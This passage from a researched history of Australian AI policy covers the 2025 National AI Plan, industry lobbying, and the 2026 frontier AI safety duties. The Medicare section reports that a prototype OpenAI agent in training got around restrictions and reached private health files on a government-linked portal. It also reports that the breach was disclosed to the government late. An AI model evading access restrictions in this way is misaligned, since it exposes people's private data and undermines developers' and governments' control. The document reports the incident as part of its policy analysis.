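By 11 August, four government sources, including two ministers, had told Sakkal that the government was moving away from new legislation. Ayres was working on a lighter model that would rely mostly on existing regulation and avoid red tape that could undermine Chalmers's focus on productivity. Evans reported that Chalmers had written that the government would regulate only as much as it needed to protect the public, so that the industry could grow. After the three-day roundtable, Chalmers renewed a promise to review whether AI needed new laws, according to SBS's *Australia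 may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*.

### The National AI Plan

Ayres launched the National AI Plan on 2 December. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, made existing law "the foundation" for managing AI's risks and left each regulator responsible for its own field. None of the ten guardrails became a general legal duty. The National AI Centre instead offered voluntary guidance with six practices for organisations adopting AI, and a separate voluntary guide to labelling AI-generated content.

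The Business Council said it was pleased that the Plan took up many of its proposals. The table compares the Council's main requests on regulation with the outcome.

| What the Business Council wanted | What the government decided |
|---|---|
| Existing law, with no standalone AI Act | Agreed |
| A gap analysis before any framework legislation | Continued to assess existing laws and proposed no framework legislation |
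| Enforcement by existing regulators | Agreed |
| No duties on underlying models | Imposed none, but planned to monitor and test AI capabilities |
| An AI Safety Institute without regulatory powers | Agreed to create an institute to advise ministers and regulators |
| Looser copyright rules for AI training | Ruled out a text and data mining exception |
| No wider workplace laws without a gap analysis | Left further workplace regulation open |

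The match is close on the form of regulation, but the table overstates the Business Council of Australia's influence. Australia had already committed to an AI safety institute at international summits in 2023 and 2024, as the council acknowledged in a footnote to its June report. In *National AI Plan an important step forward*, the council also objected to the Plan's many references to regulating AI at work.

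It is unclear how thorough the government's own gap analysis was. The disclosure log of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists an AI gap analysis attached to a Cabinet submission, and officials circulated "regulatory mapping" documents with drafts of the Plan in November. Officials admitted in instructions for a government-wide mapping of AI harms, released by the Department of Home Affairs, that time was limited and that the exercise would not cover every relevant responsibility or reform. The government kept the option of legislating, and wrote that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation.

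### Access and influence

Technology companies had ample access to ministers while the policy was changing. According to diary entries that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released, Ayres was scheduled to meet James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, on 5 June, two hours before a meeting with the Tech Council. He was also scheduled to meet OpenAI on 30 June and the Tech Council again on 16 September. A week before the launch, he, Chalmers and two other ministers were due to meet the head of Google's global infrastructure. Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, led a delegation to the United States in August to meet OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services.

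The diary release covers only technology industry heads, so it cannot show whether unions had less access. Unions and civil society groups took part in briefings on the Plan that Ayres oversaw, according to Capital Brief's *Labor holds briefings with tech companies, unions on national AI plan*. The Tech Council also had regular access under Husic, but access alone had not stopped the guardrails. They were still going ahead between January and March 2025, when the council attended four government meetings on AI policy and chaired two of them.

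Kate Pounder, the well-connected former chief executive of the Tech Council, was an advocate for OpenAI. Emails from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) include her messages to Ayres's office in August about OpenAI's first Australian office. In November she arranged a "follow up discussion" with senior officials and copied in Simon Writer, who was handling drafts of the Plan. In December she sent ministers' staff details of an event on the 5th, three days after the Plan's launch. At the event, OpenAI announced a data-centre partnership in Sydney and AI training for more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. The timing gave the government good investment news to accompany its new policy, but it does not establish that OpenAI offered the investment in return for dropping the guardrails.

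The drafts of the Plan also show signs of pressure from the other side of the debate. In emails published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), the minister's office asked officials to expand the section on how AI affects workers. Between 16 and 27 November, a promise of "consultation" with workers became one of "meaningful consultation". The department released only fragments, so other passages may have changed in industry's favour.

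The strongest evidence that lobbying influenced the decision is the speed of the reversal. In early June officials were calling the demand for a gap analysis a delaying tactic, and by mid-August ministers were preparing to rely on existing law. But in those ten weeks the Commission also called for a gap analysis, based on its earlier research, and Chalmers was looking for ways to raise productivity. Husic, the guardrails' main advocate, had already left the ministry, for reasons unrelated to AI as far as the reporting shows.

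The international setting had also changed. The Trump administration was hostile to the EU's approach, Britain had put its own plans on hold, and Australia was negotiating a technology agreement with the United States. These changes made it easier for ministers to agree with industry, so the effect of the lobbying is hard to isolate.

### Copyright as a comparison

Industry had the same access to the government when it asked for looser copyright rules, but it did not get them. The Business Council wanted copyright reform in the Plan and pointed to the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out. Google lobbied the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, on copyright and AI regulation (Panichi, 2025, *Copyright laws on AI training should boost innovation, Google told Australian government*). In its August report,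 the Productivity Commission asked for views on an exception.

The government ruled one out in October and confirmed the decision in the Plan. It continued to consult on other changes to copyright law. In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese again rejected calls to weaken the law, according to CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026).

One likely reason for the different result is that the opposition was stronger. Executives from News Corp and Nine Entertainment, two of the country's largest media companies, called the proposed exception theft, and musicians' and journalists' organisations joined them. They were defending property they already owned. Most of the people the guardrails would have protected, such as job applicants rejected by a faulty screening tool, did not know they were in that group. Unions and consumer groups spoke for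 them but had no comparable commercial stake.

Granting a copyright exception would also have required a new law, while dropping the guardrails did not. Ministers left the existing law in place in both cases, so industry may have succeeded on the guardrails as much because the government was reluctant to legislate as because it was willing to do what technology companies asked.

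## 2026: mandatory rules return for the most advanced AI

The government took 16 months to respond formally to the Senate committee's call for an AI Act. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026), tabled on 1 April, compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Fifteen weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised AI legislation after all, although his first proposals were mostly about data centres.

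### The July speech and the Office of AI

At the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese announced national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described a "significant policy pivot" and quoted his warning against leaving Australia's sovereignty and security under "the control of foreign monopolies".

In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton wrote that large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and reduce their electricity use when the grid needed it. They would also have to use water as efficiently as possible. The ministers added that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. They did not propose any duty to test models or report incidents.

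A new Office of AI opened the same day in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It would coordinate the design of the standards and bring together AI work from across government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). This gave the Prime Minister's department a much larger role, since DISR had led the work on the guardrails.

The ministers expected to legislate the standards in early 2027. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) said that further consultation would shape the final settings. National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders, discussed the planned laws on 26 August, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026).

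### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI agent that was still in training gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for health statistics when it got around restrictions and entered a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day.

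The government therefore did not know about the breach when Albanese gave his July speech. He decided to legislate for other reasons, but the breach put the safety of the models themselves on the agenda. In September the government commissioned a rapid review of its arrangements for AI cyber breaches.

Parliament had already set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice, summarised in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

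The committee was bipartisan, but The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) soon reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter. One senator was worried about interference. If the accusation is correct, the letter is weaker evidence of what the committee would have recommended on its own.

### What the government announced in November

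On 10 November, Albanese announced six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. They would form part of the same legislation as the July standards. The duties include:

- assessing the risks of their systems;
- maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment;
- allowing independent evaluation of their models;
- disclosing their safety and security frameworks on a continuing basis;
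- rapidly notifying the government of incidents.

In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White described the plan as the government's response to the breach. The duties fit that explanation, because security controls during development would apply to an agent still in training, and compulsory notification would address the delay between June and September.

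The government also released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The review recommended that the government consider making AI companies report misaligned behaviour (when a system acts against its developer's intentions) as well as cyber incidents. It also recommended considering criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. By accepting the recommendations, the government agreed to consider these penalties, not to introduce them.

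None of this was law by early December. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set a date for introducing the bill, although it was still expected to do so in early 2027. Albanese said penalties would be significant, but the government had not specified amounts. It was also unclear whether a poor result in an independent evaluation would stop a company from releasing a model.

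The Joint Select Committee published its final report later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported the safety regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also recommended a way for creators to be paid when developers train models on their work, with penalties for companies that did not comply.

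### How the rules differ from the 2024 guardrails

The 2026 plan covers far fewer companies than the guardrails would have, but it includes the dedicated regulator that much of industry had opposed.

| | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
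| What triggers the duties | A high-risk use, or the development of any general-purpose model | Developing the most technologically advanced models |
| Outside checks | A conformity assessment, which developers might have done themselves | Independent evaluation of models |
| Incident reports | Deployers report to developers | Companies report to the government |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators under Options 1 and 2; an independent regulator under Option 3 | A new AI safety regulator |
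| Status in December 2026 | Dropped in 2025 | Announced, but not yet law |

The plan resembles a small version of Option 3, with its own statute and enforcer. The Senate committee had wanted a much broader plan, and Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) explicitly listed general-purpose models among high-risk uses.

The law's trigger will be difficult to draft because the models that count as "the most technologically advanced" will keep changing. Parliament or the regulator will have to decide how advanced a model must be for the law to cover it. The AIIA's 2024 objection to fixed computation thresholds matters much more for a law that applies only to the most advanced models than for a broader one.

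The guardrails might not have prevented the Medicare breach. DISR had designed the conformity assessment for systems about to go on the market, and OpenAI's agent was still in training. Under DISR's proposal, deployers would have sent incident reports to developers, so the government would not have learned from them what a developer's own agent had done. Other parts of the 2024 proposal were more relevant, including adversarial testing and the disclosure of some training runs, but officials could know that a training run was under way without knowing that the model had broken into a government website.

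The breach also exposed a weakness in the argument that existing law was enough. The rapid review recommended considering compulsory reports from AI companies, a step that would have made little sense if the law already clearly required them. But the breach is weak evidence for the rest of the 2024 scheme, because it did not involve hiring, credit or the other everyday decisions that the guardrails would have covered.

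### Companies that only deploy AI

The November plan places no new duties on ordinary businesses that use AI. It does not cover an employer that screens CVs with an AI tool, or the firm that built the tool, unless that firm also develops frontier models. The supplier of the underlying model may have duties, but a safety and security evaluation of that model would not necessarily show whether the finished tool marks down women.

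Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* described the rules as covering companies "developing and operating" frontier models. Depending on the drafting, the rules could cover a cloud company that runs another developer's model, but they are unlikely to cover every business with a chatbot.

Other government plans could reach deployers. In the consumer-safety priorities that ministers published later in July, the Attorney-General's Department included plans to:

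- legislate a digital duty of care that makes AI companies build in safety from the start;
- consult on a second round of privacy reform;
- pursue workplace AI safety through a forum of government, employers and unions;
- examine consumer law for risks such as surveillance pricing, in which retailers use personal data to set prices.

Only the duty of care came with a commitment to legislate. According to Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*, it would require companies to assess and reduce risks before harm occurs, whereas the current Online Safety Act relies on user complaints. DISR's guardrails took the same preventive approach, but the duty of care priority names AI companies and not the businesses that use their products.

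The legal scholar Henry Fraser welcomed the government's renewed energy but thought the priorities were mostly old initiatives that it had neglected for months or years. He also thought they did not fit well under the heading of AI safety. Privacy reform and a review of consumer law would matter to a rejected job applicant, but neither was a new response to AI.

Deployers do face one new duty with a fixed date, under an Act that parliament passed in 2024. It takes effect on 10 December 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*). Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. This duty overlaps with the sixth guardrail, on informing people, but is weaker because an employer could comply with a general statement on its website,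 without telling applicants directly.

The Joint Select Committee heard that staff often felt managers had imposed AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation, but did not try to restore the other workplace duties for deployers.

### How industry responded

The Business Council of Australia supported the idea of national standards in July but resisted their main binding element. Its chief executive, Bran Black, wrote in *Over-regulation would strangle Australia's AI ambitions*, "Over-regulate and the opportunity will pass us by." He argued that badly designed rules would push investment and jobs overseas without stopping AI.

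He was more specific on television the day after the speech, according to the Business Council of Australia's transcript, *BCA Chief Executive Bran Black interview with Laura Jayes, Sky AM Agenda*. He accepted that the public could reasonably expect data centres to supply new power and use little water, but he wanted governments to give preference to projects that did so rather than make it compulsory. He said US investors had told him that about a trillion dollars, mainly for data centres, would need to be invested within 12 to 18 months.

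Black's main example was AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre company that had chosen to invest $42 billion in India. He said India offered easier approvals and almost 20 years free of tax. The tax treatment alone could explain much of the decision, so the example is weak evidence that Australian standards would drive companies away. The example also concerns data centres, and a duty to report a hacking incident costs far less than a power station. Black made his argument four months before the government proposed such a duty.

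The Business Council kept its earlier position on workplace law. Black opposed any change because government data showed employment still growing, even in the sectors most exposed to AI. This growth is a reasonable answer to predictions of mass job losses, but it has little bearing on whether employers use AI fairly when they hire or monitor people.

No minister appears to have replied to Black directly, but the government argued the opposite about investment. In July the ministers argued that national standards would speed up approvals and simplify compliance. In November the government presented the frontier duties as a way to build trust and attract investment, and Albanese called public acceptance "absolutely critical". Black also wrote that trust makes adoption possible, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether binding rules would create trust. Neither published an estimate of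 how the rules would affect investment.

OpenAI changed its position the most. It had favoured licensing in 2023 and deregulation by 2025. In October 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary inquiry for the breach. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that let staff stop training if a model used the internet in ways it should not, and that the company would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents.

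Kwon's statement was a real but narrow concession. It covered incident reports, which are probably less burdensome than independent evaluation or a regulator that can impose penalties. OpenAI had also just shown what could happen without a reporting duty, and it had a large data-centre project in Sydney to protect.

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, another national business association, told the inquiry that the conversation should "move beyond the hype and risks of AI" towards competition and productivity, according to The Queenslander's *Business lobby looks beyond the hype and risks of AI* (2026). The chamber asked for practical guidance for each industry and for training in data and cybersecurity. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, planned to tell the same inquiry that almost half of the Australians in its 2025 research thought AI's risks outweighed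 its benefits.

It is unclear how the Tech Council, DIGI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic responded to the November plan, or whether the Business Council commented on it. Their earlier positions suggest reasons for both opposition and support. The plan conflicts with the Tech Council's opposition since 2023 to a single AI regulator and with the Business Council's 2025 argument against duties on underlying models. But its narrow scope excludes most of the Business Council's members, and Microsoft had asked in 2023 for definitions that treated foundation models as a narrow class.

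Groups outside the industry associations responded more warmly. The ACTU, which had demanded an AI Act in 2025, backed the regulator in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. The Australian Information Security Association, a body for cybersecurity professionals, supported tougher penalties and compulsory safety reporting, and called for stronger legal accountability for developers when their systems cause harm, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Australia urged to hold AI developers liable for harm*.
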